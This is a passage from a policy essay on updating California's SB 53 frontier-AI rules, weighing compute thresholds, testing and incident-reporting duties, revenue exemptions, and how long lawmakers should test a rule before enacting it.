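California has chosen a cautious way to update SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour a fixed threshold over a relative one. The department can only advise, and the legislature has to pass any change.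 If the legislature acted on the first report in 2027, the new number would normally apply from January 2028. By then the largest training runs could be five times bigger than when the department wrote its advice. Letting the regulator change the number would be faster, and lawmakers could reduce the risk of abuse by capping each change at, say, a factor of ten.

Officials need to start measuring before the rule takes effect. They could record which tests each developer publishes, how long models stay in internal use before release, and how many incidents become public without the developer's help. The last figure matters most because a rise in reported incidents once the rule is in force could mean that more are happening or only that developers are disclosing more of them.

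### The draft after the checks

These checks would lead to a rather different rule. Some of the changes rest on much better evidence than others.

| Change | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Count all later training, and cover models derived from larger ones | OpenAI has already moved computation to post-training | How many firms would do so to avoid the rule |
| Apply most duties only to firms with over $500 million in revenue | The number of models above 10²⁶ is growing quickly | The number of firms, and the danger from poor ones |
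| Let the regulator update the threshold every year | Training runs grow, and the computation needed for a given capability falls | Whether to follow the frontier or a level of danger |
| Start the testing duty at internal use | One serious incident during an evaluation | How long firms would otherwise keep models in-house |
| List the minimum tests | Similar behaviour under the chemical warning law | How strongly fear of lawsuits discourages testing |
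| Set reporting limits by severity | None yet, though existing laws offer models | Which limits would work, until a rehearsal |

The revenue condition comes from SB 53, which uses it to spare smaller companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model, so lawmakers who chose the second purpose for the threshold should leave the revenue condition out.

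### Is there time for this?

The main objection is that this checking takes time while the danger grows. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench bad policies and late action leaves people exposed. Delay also suits the largest developers, who can afford lawyers and economists to fill a consultation with objections and who keep working without the rule in the meantime.

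The objection is strong against a year of study, but most of these checks would be much shorter. An analyst could count the firms in a day, because the data are public. Four people could red-team a one-sentence rule in two days, and forecasters could answer the questions within a week. Only the rehearsal takes months, and it can run after the vote. Moses notes that Californian laws usually start the following January, and that an earlier start generally needs a two-thirds majority or a special route. A bill signed in September therefore leaves about three months to run the rehearsal without delaying the law. In September 2026 Governor Newsom gave state agencies only two months to prepare recommendations on independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting.

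Haste can also favour incumbents. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks objected that the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks opposes much AI regulation, but the projections support this point, which a day of counting would have revealed.

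Whether a longer check is worthwhile depends on a comparison. Another month of analysis pays if:

chance of finding a serious flaw × loss avoided by fixing it > harm the rule would have prevented that month

Suppose a month of testing has a 10% chance of catching a flaw that would cost $500 million over its lifetime. The month is then worth $50 million, so lawmakers should wait if the rule would prevent $20 million of harm in that time and act if it would prevent $100 million. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate well how much harm a rule would prevent when the harm comes from rare disasters. But the comparison shows why reversibility matters. If the regulator can fix the flaw within three months, the loss is small and there is little reason to wait. The loss is much larger if the flaw would last for 17 years, as the wording on cookies has.

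By this reasoning, lawmakers should treat the two halves of the invented rule differently. A regulator can rewrite a reporting form in a week, so the reporting duty could start at once, with limits that are corrected after the rehearsal. The reports would also provide evidence needed for the testing duty. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues for starting with transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Compulsory testing is harder to undo once auditors and test makers depend on it for their income, so it deserves a longer check. But a developer that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, so the duty to test such models should start at the same time as the reporting duty, even if the first list of tests is crude.
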